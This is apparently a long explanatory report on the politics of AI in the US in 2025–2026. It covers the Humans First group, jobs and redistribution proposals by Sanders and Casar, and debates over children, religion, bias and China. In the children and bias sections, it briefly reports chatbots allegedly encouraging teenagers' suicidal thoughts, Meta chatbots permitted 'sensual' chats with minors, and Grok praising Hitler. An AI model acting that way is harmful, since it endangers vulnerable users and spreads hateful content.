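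Allen met the leaders of the Center for AI Safety in 2025. In January 2026, two people who worked there incorporated what became Humans First, and the center lent it startup money. Humans First launched in March and called itself nonpartisan, with a left-wing coalition led by Alexander McCoy, a progressive organizer, and a right-wing one led by Amy Kremer. At a meeting in a New York church hall that month, Allen represented Trump's MAGA movement, and one of the organizers was a veteran of the Sunrise Movement, a climate group that opposes Trump.

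A month later, Humans First announced that it had become a group of "grassroots conservatives" with Kremer as chair, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). Kremer had been an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. She later ran groups that supported Trump, and she helped organize the rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, though she did not take part in the attack. Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organizer, had recommended her because she was good at getting ordinary people to turn out. Allen left the group over the split.

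In May, more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to require testing and government approval of powerful AI models, according to Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026). A Future of Life Institute poll published the same week found that 79% of Republican voters supported testing, Fortune (2026) reports. Humans First organized protests against data centers in July and released its "America First AI Policy" platform in October. The platform's proposals include export controls and visa restrictions, according to Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*. AI safety groups don't usually call for visa restrictions, but the idea is familiar to Trump's supporters.

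Conservative outlets accused Humans First of being a front for the left. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* called it "astroturf", meaning a campaign by wealthy interests that passes itself off as a popular movement. Berrien's *Fake MAGA?*, in the Daily Wire, pointed to the group's liberal organizers and its use of Action Network, an online platform for progressive causes. Curtis (2026) made a similar charge in Townhall, in *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers*. A source familiar with the administration told Axios, for *AI scrambles the political map*, that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House.

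Some of this is true. An AI safety group did create Humans First, and the safety group had received more than $10.5 million from Moskovitz's main philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, which disclosed this in its article. But a link to effective altruism does not make an organization left-wing, and many of the people Humans First hired after April had worked for Trump or his campaigns. Berrien also describes the nonpartisan label as a retreat from the America First label, but the nonpartisan label came first.

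Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given money to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First had taken none from him, and that she didn't know him. "I'm not for sale," she told the Washington Examiner. She said the group had split because the left and right use different language and an organizer needs the trust of her own side. When critics pointed to protesters with anti-Trump signs, the group's spokesman, Chris Barron, said MAGA had also grown by converting people.

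The reply left important questions about funding unanswered. As of August, Humans First had not repaid the loan, Kremer would not say how large it was, and the group did not answer Transformer's questions about other funders. Kremer was valuable as a messenger because conservatives could believe she was speaking for herself, and secrecy about money makes that harder. The quick change of label probably hurt too, since it fit the accusation that someone was repackaging a product. If the group had disclosed its funding at launch, critics would have had much less to reveal.

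Credibility also depended on the audience. Kremer's record made it hard to question her loyalty to Trump, but some free-market conservatives saw her as a dangerous radical. At a data center protest in New Jersey, some progressives worried about the politics of her group, Humans First. The local organizer, Renee Spaziani, learned only that day that Kremer had helped organize the January 6 rally. Most protesters knew little about Humans First beyond its name and had come because of the data center, so Kremer's reputation could not have influenced their decision to attend.

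The accusations may not have reached many ordinary conservatives either. Transformer found the criticism mostly on the social network X and in private conversations in Washington. Criticism there could still badly damage a group that planned to influence Trump.

### Do groups create opinion?

*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in late 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, blamed Americans' hostility to AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex". The timing doesn't fit his explanation well, because concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has barely changed since, even though advocacy groups had far more money by 2026. The extinction statement and other early warnings may have contributed to that jump, but so may the release of ChatGPT, and the polls can't separate their effects.

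Many activists also had a grievance before they joined a group. The Boise bassist objected to AI companies using copyrighted music. Bart and Amy Snyder, Republican farmers in Indiana, began campaigning after they learned that a data center would go up 300 yards from their home. Mickle reports that Michael Grayston, a pastor in Texas, was already upset that an AI companion had nearly ended a friend's marriage when he held a discussion at his church with the leader of an AI safety nonprofit. The nonprofit gave him information and arguments, and he went on to speak at other churches and help write materials for religious leaders.

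Even The Dossier concedes that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may genuinely distrust AI. It argues that the organizers "didn't build these views" but "harvested them".

Groups probably have more influence over beliefs about catastrophic risk, because few people would encounter the idea in daily life. Headlines and warning articles changed those beliefs in experiments, and the account of the Hugging Face incident seems to have changed them too. Groups also turn general unease into particular demands, since someone who is angry about a chatbot is unlikely to come up with a federal testing program alone. Conservatives in the dial tests disliked "more regulation" but accepted specific measures, such as government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis.

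The public's concerns have changed what the groups talk about, too. In *The pro-human movement is winning*, a Future of Life Institute statement issued after the midterms, Kleinman (2026) accuses AI companies of selling companions to children, replacing workers and forcing data centers on communities. The statement doesn't mention extinction, the danger the institute is best known for warning about. The phrase "pro-human" can cover all of these complaints, which helps a group claim a large following. But Spaziani and her neighbors could stop their data center without having an opinion on whether the government should test AI models.

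## AI in the argument over jobs, wealth and equality

The left and right can both apply their long-standing economic views, unchanged, to complaints about AI, such as those about lost jobs, high electricity bills and rich technology companies. Left-wing politicians generally want to tax large companies more, strengthen unions and expand the welfare state. Right-wing politicians generally reply that low taxes and light regulation make everyone richer.

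Other parts of the issue don't fit the usual left-right divide. The workers most exposed to AI include well-paid lawyers and programmers, whom the left usually wants to tax more. Building data centers provides work for construction unions, which have long supported Democrats, but the party's left wing wants to stop the construction. A Republican president has talked about the public owning part of AI companies, although his party has traditionally defended free markets.

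### Leicht's prediction

In August 2025, the policy analyst Anton Leicht predicted that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to turn against AI over jobs. The argument in Leicht's *AI & Jobs* has four steps:

1. An anti-AI message about jobs suits Democrats. Their populists already attack large corporations, and they can accuse Republicans of selling out workers to technology companies.
2. Republicans are in office while companies build and deploy AI, so voters won't believe them if they campaign against it. It would also anger the "tech right", the investors and founders allied with the party who want fast AI development.
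3. Young, urban office workers are the most exposed to AI and lean Democratic, so Democrats will face more pressure to act.
4. Republicans can reply that AI infrastructure creates blue-collar jobs.

Some Democrats, mostly on the party's left, took up the jobs message in 2026. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the most active of them, complained that consultants were telling candidates to avoid talking about AI so that the industry's super PACs wouldn't spend millions against them, according to Straight Arrow News' *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*. He also urged Democrats to refuse the industry's campaign support, Common Dreams reported. Interviewed by the podcast ChinaTalk before the midterms, Leicht thought many politicians in both parties were "still hiding" and would act only in 2027, after seeing how much voters cared. There is little sign that the message won votes,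 since the Democrats' lead on AI in Quinnipiac's poll was about the same as their lead in general.

Being in office restricted Trump more than it restricted other Republicans. He opposed strict regulation all year, as Leicht's argument would predict. But Senator Josh Hawley had already joined Mark Warner, a Democrat, on a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Hawley cited projections of 10–20% unemployment within five years when he announced the bill, according to Sen. Mark Warner's office (2025). Trump also proposed that Americans receive shares in AI companies, which let him sound populist without regulating anything.

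The evidence better supports Leicht's claim about exposed workers. The most exposed counties mostly vote Democratic, and Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to expect AI to harm their careers, although many Republicans were worried too. Leicht had suggested that Republican voters might enjoy seeing coastal professionals lose their jobs. But in the later interview, Leicht expected broad sympathy for young people who can't start a career, because so many voters have children or know someone in that position.

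The blue-collar message fared worst over the year. Leicht had seen the beginnings of it in Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and thought that even a few new jobs could support it if politicians held enough events at construction sites. But AI data centers are difficult places to campaign. By late 2026, 70% of Americans opposed building them in their area, according to a Gallup poll cited by Giella (2026) in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, and in November voters approved nearly all the local measures restricting them.

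The message may still have worked, because someone can oppose a data center nearby and give Republicans credit for construction jobs elsewhere. The number of jobs may be a bigger problem. Leicht doubted that trades such as plumbing and electrical work could absorb many displaced office workers, since most of the data centers will eventually be finished.

### Sanders's program

Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont who sits with the Democrats, has the most ambitious left-wing program on AI. In March 2026, he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a temporary ban on building and upgrading AI data centers.

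Under the text of Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws to:

- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers, and share AI companies' wealth with the public;
- stop new data centers from raising electricity bills, harming the environment or receiving subsidies;
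- let affected communities reject data centers, and make sure that those they accept create union jobs.

Congress would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. Some of these conditions, such as preventing job displacement, are so broad that opponents of AI could always argue that Congress had not yet met them.

Sanders justified the construction ban on grounds of unemployment, inequality and extinction, largely by quoting the people building AI. The bill cites Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will replace all jobs, and Dario Amodei's that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. It also lists the net worth of five billionaires, starting with Musk's $826.6 billion, and cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI wipes out humanity. But executives have an incentive to exaggerate what their products will do,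 which weakens their predictions as evidence.

Some of Sanders's natural allies dislike the combination. The labor journalist Brian Merchant told Understanding AI that talk of extinction was "alienating among certain people on the labor left" (*Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*). Many of them think companies exaggerate the pace of AI progress, whereas AI safety groups are worried because progress is so fast.

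Another objection is that companies would build elsewhere. A developer withdrew a plan for a data center in Matthews, North Carolina, then proposed a similar one a hundred miles away. OpenAI is building a huge data center in the United Arab Emirates. A national ban would stop companies from moving projects within the country. To discourage them from building abroad, the bill would also prohibit exports of AI computing hardware to countries without similar laws. But that would do little to slow China's AI companies if they could use Chinese chips.

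The economic objection is harder to answer, because data center spending has become so large that stopping it could cause a recession. When a podcast host raised this with Sanders, he replied that companies should have thought of it before investing so much, adding, "Reap what you sow" (Tangermann, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Says He Wants to Stop AI Data Centers*). He was blaming the companies, but in a recession many of the people who lost their jobs would be electricians and waiters who had never invested in AI.

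The bill had almost no chance of passing a Republican Congress, but it could help build a coalition. It offered people fighting a local data center the pause they wanted, and unions and AI safety groups could support that pause as leverage for their own demands. Hawley sympathized with "the real concern people have" behind the proposal but did not endorse the bill.

Sanders later went beyond data centers. In June, he proposed that the public own half of the largest AI companies. In September, he and Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, as PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). On December 1, Sanders called AI a national emergency.

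### The Progressive Caucus

Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, the main group of left-wing Democrats in the House, with more than 100 members. In April 2026, the caucus announced a "New Affordability Agenda" of ten proposals, from cheaper insulin to two weeks of guaranteed paid vacation. Only one was mainly about AI. It would ban "surveillance pricing", in which a company uses AI and personal data to set each customer's price. For example, an airline might charge more to someone whose searches suggest a family funeral. Casar has accused Delta Air Lines of using this technology, but Delta denies using personal data to set prices.

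AI therefore entered the agenda as a cost-of-living issue, which gave it a broad audience. The American Prospect (2026) reported that every proposal had at least 65% support in polling by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, and that one of the agenda's co-authors was a swing-district Democrat who did not belong to the caucus. Ryan Bourne of the libertarian Cato Institute called the package a left-wing wish list in *The Congressional Progressive Caucus Affordability Agenda Is a Dud* (Bourne, 2026) and argued that expanding supply would lower prices more simply. A ban on surveillance pricing could also end some discounts, since companies can use the same customer data to charge poorer people less.

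Proposals to address unemployment came later. In August, Casar introduced a bill to tax AI companies and spend the money on public jobs. In October, he and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the House Financial Services Committee, led a resolution against bailing out companies if an AI bubble burst. The resolution also promised aggressive federal help for workers, retirees and low-income communities in a downturn, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus' *Reps. Casar, Waters Lead Democratic Resolution Opposing A.I. Bubble Bailout* (2026). That promise partly answers the recession objection to Sanders's moratorium, though the resolution itself does not create any benefits.

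Democrats won the House in November. Birenbaum (2026) reports in *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority* that Casar will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries, and is presenting the caucus's agenda as the whole party's. Until January 2029, Trump can veto whatever Congress passes, so a House vote on these ideas would mainly show which Democrats support them.

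### Five ways to share the gains

The main proposals differ in who would pay and what people would receive.

| Proposal | Who pays | What people receive | Support on the left | Support on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on AI use | AI companies and some of their customers | Public jobs | Casar and some candidates | Very little |
| Higher corporate tax | Profitable companies of all kinds | Whatever Congress funds | Most Democrats | Very little |
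| Public ownership | AI companies' shareholders | Shares and some control | Sanders | Trump, in a milder form |
| Direct payments | A public fund or taxpayers | Cash | Sanders | Trump, through shares |
| Retraining | Taxpayers | Courses and career advice | Many Democrats | Many Republicans |

**Taxes on AI use.** Rep. Greg Casar's bill would tax large AI companies on their revenue from AI or on the value of the "tokens" they sell, whichever is higher. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes, and companies usually charge by the token. A company that runs a freely available model itself and uses it to cut labor costs would pay the tax. The money would fund grants for work such as building housing and caring for children and the elderly, according to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). Tom Steyer's campaign in California and Alex Bores's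 in New York also raised the idea of a token tax.

Leicht objects that such a tax discourages helpful uses of AI along with harmful ones. Suppose one firm fires half its staff and spends $100,000 on AI, while a similar firm keeps everyone and spends $200,000 on AI to help them work. If AI companies pass the tax on to customers, the firm that kept its staff pays twice as much of it.

Casar's tax rate would rise with unemployment so that the jobs program could grow when people needed it. This would work well if AI companies were prospering by replacing workers, but badly if unemployment rose because an AI bubble had burst. For example, if the rate doubled from 5% to 10% while AI revenue fell by half, the tax would raise no extra money.

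**Higher corporate taxes.** Leicht would rather raise the existing corporate income tax, which collects money from whoever profits, whether that is the AI developer, the chipmaker or a bank that uses AI well. Democrats have long wanted a higher rate, while Republicans cut it from 35% to 21% in 2017. ChinaTalk's host, Jordan Schneider, objected that governments usually tax things they want less of, such as cigarettes, and they don't want fewer growing companies. Leicht replied that governments already tax work, which they don't want to discourage either. In practice, companies can also move profits to low-tax countries, and a company that replaces its workers but still loses money would pay nothing.

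**Public ownership.** Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, and put the shares in a public fund. It would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reports. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI business. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, could use its votes to block decisions it considered harmful. According to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's office, the companies would bear any losses if their value fell. The government's shares would also lose value in that case, though it would not have paid for them.

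Trump has looked for a milder version. He had already taken government stakes in Intel and IBM, and in June he planned to meet AI companies about giving Americans equity, though no legal mechanism for this existed, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). At a valuation of $850 billion, that stake would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 per American. But Sanders told NPR that Sam Altman "was not enthusiastic" about giving up half (*Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI*).

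Critics on the right worry that a government that owned AI companies would never let them fail, as Kimball (2026) argues in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*. Leicht adds that officials would have a financial reason to protect those few companies from competitors and from rules that cut their profits. Spreading the fund across many industries would reduce this conflict of interest, but the fund would then resemble the whole stock market. Leicht thinks a corporate income tax can already collect a share of those profits.

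**Direct payments.** Sanders hopes the fund will pay every American more than $1,000 a year. A 5% dividend on $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. But large technology companies usually pay less than 1%, and even a 1% dividend would give each person only about $206. The fund could sell shares to pay more, but it would gradually lose its shareholder votes.

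Even $1,000 is less than a week's pay for the typical full-time American worker, so it could not replace a lost job. It would be much more useful as a supplement to low wages. Alaska, a Republican state, has paid its residents yearly from an oil-financed investment fund since the 1980s, which suggests that conservatives can accept cash payments when they see them as the public's share of a resource. According to Leicht, some people who have studied much larger payments would prefer a job guarantee because people would still have useful work.

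**Retraining** is the least controversial idea. CBS News reported in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) that many of the bills in Congress in October 2026 would have created training programs. Trump's AI Action Plan also supported retraining. Retraining costs less than large payments and doesn't require anyone to take a side on corporate power.

It is hard to know what to train people for. A bookkeeper might spend a year learning another office job that AI can do by the time the course ends. Congress has considered paying for better information, including a $6 million forecasting competition described in Nextgov's *AI’s impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, would instead give people more time to find work by doubling the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if joblessness jumped.

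Neither helps someone who has never had a job. Leicht tentatively favors subsidizing companies that hire junior office workers, because AI can now do many of their tasks and companies may stop training the experienced staff they will need later. Leicht concedes that this may only delay the problem if AI learns to do senior jobs as well.

### Growth and cheap access

Many people on the right and in the center think workers gain more from growth and cheap AI than from redistribution. For example, a roofer who can't afford a lawyer could use AI to check a contract for almost nothing. Leicht expects lawyers and accountants to lobby for laws requiring a human to do their work. Such laws would work against equality, because they would protect some fairly well-paid people by keeping prices high for everyone else.

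Strong job protection can also backfire. Leicht argues that German companies hesitate to hire people they can't easily dismiss, and that workers there are slow to move from old industries to new ones. When electric cars disrupted the car industry, protected workers at uncompetitive companies were still at risk because their employers could fail.

Politicians who accept this argument draw different conclusions from it. Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would let AI companies apply for exemptions from existing federal regulations to test new products. Warner's draft AI AGENT Act would require large platforms to accept AI agents chosen by their users, and would require those agents to safeguard users' data. Both measures might make AI cheaper or more useful, but Warner's relies on new regulation.

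The argument works well for people who keep their jobs. If AI lowers a household's expenses by 5% and the household's pay doesn't change, it is better off. If its pay also falls by 10%, it can afford about 5% less. Cheap translation helps a small exporter but does little for a translator who has lost every client to AI. Workers as a group could still come out ahead if competition between AI companies kept prices low and new jobs appeared, but growth alone doesn't guarantee either.

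### If labor loses its bargaining power

Workers can bargain when an employer would lose money without them. Studios still needed writers during the 2023 Hollywood strikes, and the writers won a ban on being replaced with generative AI. A studio that could make films without writers could wait for a strike to end. Transformative AI could put many employers in that position. Workers would then have to ask the government for what they used to demand from their employers, and unions are not well prepared for this. Merchant told Understanding AI that even the head of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, probably wouldn't have a clear answer about what AI policy should achieve.

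This could strengthen the old economic divide. If AI pushed down the wages that both a warehouse worker and a corporate lawyer depend on, they would share an interest in taxing its owners. On the two-axis map of American politics, the line between the parties would turn back toward its vertical position in 1960. In *Progressive lawmakers prepare AI regulation push* (2026), Casar told Semafor that the local fights over data centers were "tremors of a bigger political earthquake" that would come when people lost their jobs.

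But the old divide also depended on unions, which would lose members and dues as jobs disappeared. And many Americans get part of their income from capital. A retired teacher whose pension fund owns technology shares and an unemployed graduate might both vote Democratic today, but a heavy tax on AI companies would hurt the teacher and help the graduate. If a public fund sent every American a yearly check from AI companies' profits, the same conflict could arise within a single household, because even voters who had lost their jobs to AI would have a reason to protect those profits.

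Whether workers unite could depend on how quickly job losses spread across occupations. If AI replaced translators one year, bookkeepers the next and paralegals the year after, each group would be a small minority when it asked for help, and the others might settle for exemptions for their own occupations. If many occupations lost work at once, far more people would want the same policies at the same election. US unemployment was still low in 2026, so neither scenario had been tested.

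## AI in arguments over children, religion, bias and the nation

Many people object to AI for reasons that have little to do with jobs or money. A mother may worry about what a chatbot tells her son at night, and a pastor may dislike selling artificial friends to lonely people. They can form these views without knowing how a language model works, because people often judge an unfamiliar technology by connecting it to a group they already like or dislike, such as Silicon Valley executives, or to a value they already defend, such as parents' authority over their children.

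The connection can depend on how people first hear about the technology. Dan Kahan, who led the nanotechnology study, has compared the vaccines for hepatitis B and human papillomavirus (HPV). Both viruses spread through sex, and US health officials recommended vaccinating children against both. Most parents learned about the hepatitis B vaccine from a doctor, and few objected. When the HPV vaccine arrived in 2006, its manufacturer campaigned for states to require it for schoolgirls. Many parents therefore first heard about it from politicians and activists arguing over sex and parental rights, and most states never required it.

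Americans have connected AI to children, religion, bias and rivalry with China. Some of these connections unite left and right, while others divide them.

### Children and families

Companion chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. When the nonprofit Common Sense Media surveyed 1,060 American teenagers in 2025, 72% had tried one and about half used them regularly.

Most of the political attention came from lawsuits. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the companion service Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son became attached to one of its characters and died by suicide. The company argued that free speech rights protected its chatbot's output. A federal judge let the case go ahead in May 2025, and the two sides agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving the free speech question open. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI, alleging that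 ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts.

Conservatives and liberals can both fit such cases into what they already believe. Many conservatives see companies coming between parents and children or exposing children to sexual material, while many liberals see a dangerous, untested product. When Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation within a day, and Democrats condemned the company too.

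The two sides also support similar laws. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that October to ban AI companions for minors. In 2025, Democratic-led California required companion services to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and remind young users that they are talking to a machine, and Republican-led Utah passed rules for mental health chatbots. Even in his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump told officials not to ask Congress to override those on child safety.

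Voters in both parties seem to respond as well. The best evidence is still Toscano and Stone's experiment, in which supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties. Stephanie Stewart, a junior-high science teacher in Utah, uses AI to prepare assignments but worries about its effects on children. "You've got to protect kids. You've got to protect teens," she told Ortutay and Sanders. Stewart called herself "kind of moderate" and expected little from either party.

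The main disagreement is about how strict the rules should be, and it doesn't closely follow party lines. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the companion law but vetoed a stricter bill from his own party, which he thought might stop minors from using chatbots altogether.

Even broad agreement may not produce a national law. In 2024, the Senate passed the Kids Online Safety Act, which covered social media, by 91 votes to 3, but the House never voted on it in that Congress. Some Republicans feared that officials would use it to censor conservatives, and some liberal groups feared its use against material for gay and transgender teenagers. A ban on AI companions for minors raises another problem, because companies would have to check the age of every user, including adults who don't want to show identification.

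### Religion and human dignity

Religious conservatives were among the first people on the right to attack AI as a moral danger. Some did so in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which *NatCon Day 1* (DeSanto, 2025) describes as a once-fringe gathering that is now an important forum for conservatives. Hawley told the audience that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist." Other critics there objected to sexualized chatbots, students who no longer think for themselves, and technology executives with no loyalty to the country.

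People on the left would agree with some of these complaints but might not agree with the remedies. Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist who spoke at the conference, warned about mass unemployment, as Bernie Sanders does. But Miller also warned that paying everyone a basic income would lead to a kind of communism, while Sanders wants a public fund to send every American a check.

The conference did not represent the whole right either. *How AI Is Splitting the Right* (Nicastro, 2026) describes conservatives as divided over how to approach AI, and *AI loses a Dallas debate* (Smith, 2026) reports the same division at a forum on AI regulation a year after the conference.

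Pope Leo XIV gave religious critics a fuller argument in May 2026 with *Magnifica Humanitas*, his first encyclical (a formal letter on Catholic teaching). He wrote in it that AI systems have no body, feel no joy or pain, and do not know from within what love or responsibility means. In a speech on October 30, which the Vatican published as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026), he said that machines are tools and not persons, and that giving them rights or legal personhood "risks obscuring human responsibility." The quotation is from the English text reproduced in *Report from the Vatican* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026).

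Companies are legal persons even though they have no minds, which means they can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. If a chatbot had this status and harmed a child, its developer might argue that the parents should sue the chatbot, which might own nothing. The pope said victims would be left to confront "a faceless entity."

Many American politicians in both parties would accept this argument. Idaho and Utah, both Republican states, had already passed laws against legal personhood for AI. In September 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced a bill to let people sue AI developers under the rules for defective products, which would hold developers responsible, as the pope wants.

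Other parts of Leo XIV's speech fit less well with the views of the American right. He warned that entering people into border control databases can reduce them to data points, asked governments to move toward banning lethal autonomous weapons, and wanted companies and governments to share the benefits of AI with those most in need. He also called for effective international institutions, which many nationalists distrust. Without naming Trump or anyone else, he criticized people who treat AI development as merely a race to be won.

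Reactions to the encyclical suggest that it has admirers and critics on both the left and the right. Writing on the conservative site Hot Air, Welborn (2026), in *AI, Papal Encyclicals, and Eternal Hubris*, criticized its length and political themes. The socialist magazine Jacobin, in *The Human Soul of the Fight to Control AI* (2026), welcomed it but complained that Leo was less clear than Pope Francis about who could mobilize against corporations. Francis had tried to strengthen unions and popular movements. According to McLellan (2026), in *Bill Gates and Silicon Valley congressman latest to endorse pope's AI encyclical*, the encyclical was still gaining support among technology leaders and policymakers three months after its release.

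Pope Leo's net favorability was +37, the highest of the public figures tested, in a poll reported in America Magazine's *Trump trails Pope Leo by 54 points in favorability rating* (2026). Trump's was −17. But people can like a pope and ignore his political views. In *Cross-Pressuring Conservative Catholics?* (2016), Nan Li and colleagues studied the effect of Pope Francis's 2015 climate encyclical. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned about climate change than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew about the encyclical also gave the pope less credibility on climate change.

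Leo has a better chance of reaching conservatives than Francis had, because AI was far less partisan in 2026 than climate change was in 2015. Many Americans also want to keep AI out of religious life. In a 2025 Pew survey, 73% said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. But if Trump made opposition to the encyclical a test of loyalty, Republicans might react to it as many conservatives did to Francis's letter.

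### Bias

Both left and right accuse AI of bias, but they want companies to correct it in opposite directions.

The left's complaint is mainly about discrimination. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them was wrong about more than a third of darker-skinned women. Civil rights groups have since raised similar concerns about software that screens job applicants, tenants and borrowers.

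The right's complaint is mainly about "woke AI," meaning systems that promote progressive views on race and gender. In July 2025, Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government," which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is "truth-seeking," which means that a model's answers should put facts and historical accuracy first and indicate uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality," developers should not build partisan judgments into those answers. The order lists diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of an ideology to keep out.

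The order covers only what the government buys, so a company can still sell a progressive chatbot to the public. But most companies would rather not maintain two versions of an expensive model, so the order gives them a reason to change the public version.

One of the order's examples shows how an attempt to address the left's complaint gave the right a new one. Critics had shown that image generators mostly produced white men when asked for a picture of a chief executive. Google tried to make its Gemini model show a wider range of people, but in February 2024 users found that it also did this for historical figures, producing Black Founding Fathers and Asian soldiers in Nazi uniform. Google apologized and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for several months.

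| System | Common complaint on the left | Common complaint on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Image generators | They show white men in powerful jobs | They change the race of historical figures |
| Chatbots | They repeat racist and sexist stereotypes | They lecture users and favor progressive views |
| Hiring and lending software | It rejects too many minority applicants | Rules against bias force companies to favor minorities |

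Engineers can fix some of these faults without choosing a political side. They can make a face-analysis program more accurate for everyone, and they can stop an image generator from depicting Nazis as Asian. Lending algorithms are harder to fix because the two sides disagree about what fairness means.

Suppose a bank's software scores 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 60 people in group A and 40 in group B get a high score. The score predicts repayment equally well in both groups. If the bank lends to everyone with a high score, it approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, which many people on the left would call discrimination. To approve 50% of each, it would have to turn down ten people in group A with high scores and accept ten in group B with low scores. Many people on the right would call that discrimination, because the bank would be treating people with the same score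 differently. No software can satisfy both definitions of discrimination while the groups' scores differ.

In his December 2025 order, Trump made this argument against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, claiming the law might force AI models to "produce false results." Supporters of such laws would answer that scores often reflect past discrimination. For instance, group B might have lower scores because banks refused to lend to its members' parents.

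The public may be less divided over chatbots than politicians are. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked about 10,000 Americans to judge chatbots' answers to political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a left-leaning slant in most leading models, although Republicans saw more. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, people saw less slant. Democrats have their own example of political slant in Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, because it praised Hitler in July 2025.

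Some people who think AI is biased still oppose government regulation of it. Blaze Media's *Progressives tend to be tech optimists, but conservatives are wary* appeared before the 2024 election, when Republicans were still the more skeptical party. The article nevertheless rejected regulation as a way for others to gain control of AI, and called instead for "the right to bear our own information weapons." On this view, conservatives should respond to a progressive chatbot by building a conservative one. Each side would then have its own AI and little reason to agree on common rules.

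### The nation

The clearest evidence on how national rivalry affects opinion comes from the September 2026 Politico poll. Public First, a London polling company, interviewed 2,064 US adults online on September 13–15, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The poll found that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, including 26% who called the risk moderate and 37% who rated it higher (20% significant and 17% "almost certain").

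The timing probably raised these figures. The interviews began the day after Amodei's call for slower development, and Trump's "hoax" posts came on the second day.

*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a poll in which people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 were slightly more worried about AI than Trump voters. Nearly equal shares of both groups thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. The poll also asked whether AI was now good enough that companies should pause development to reduce the risks, or whether they should continue because of the possible benefits.

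| Answer | All adults | Harris voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least a moderate risk to humanity | 63% | 70% | 60% |
| Pause development | 48% | 58% | 44% |
| Continue development | 31% | 28% | 40% |

Harris voters preferred a pause by 30 points. Trump voters preferred it by only 4, even though most of them saw a real danger.

Concern about China helps explain why. Respondents split on whether to slow AI development at the risk of falling behind, and Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead, as Goddard reported. Someone who fears AI may reasonably oppose a US-only pause, because a Chinese company could then build the same dangerous system first.

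Competing with China matters less to people when they don't have to weigh it against safety. In AP-NORC's September poll, about half of adults called promoting innovation highly important, and slightly fewer said the same of competing with China, according to Ortutay and Sanders. Both ranked far below human control. Few people seem to regard beating China as a main goal of AI policy, but many accept it as a reason not to slow down. Stewart, the Utah teacher, disagreed and couldn't see why competition should stop Americans from being "more humane about it."

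Someone who opposes a pause by the United States alone might support one that China also observed. Survey questions about falling behind China don't measure this, so they may underestimate support for a joint pause. But a joint pause would need a treaty and inspectors, and some nationalists who distrust AI companies also distrust international organizations. They would find it hard to support a joint pause, even though no other kind answers the argument that the United States would fall behind China.

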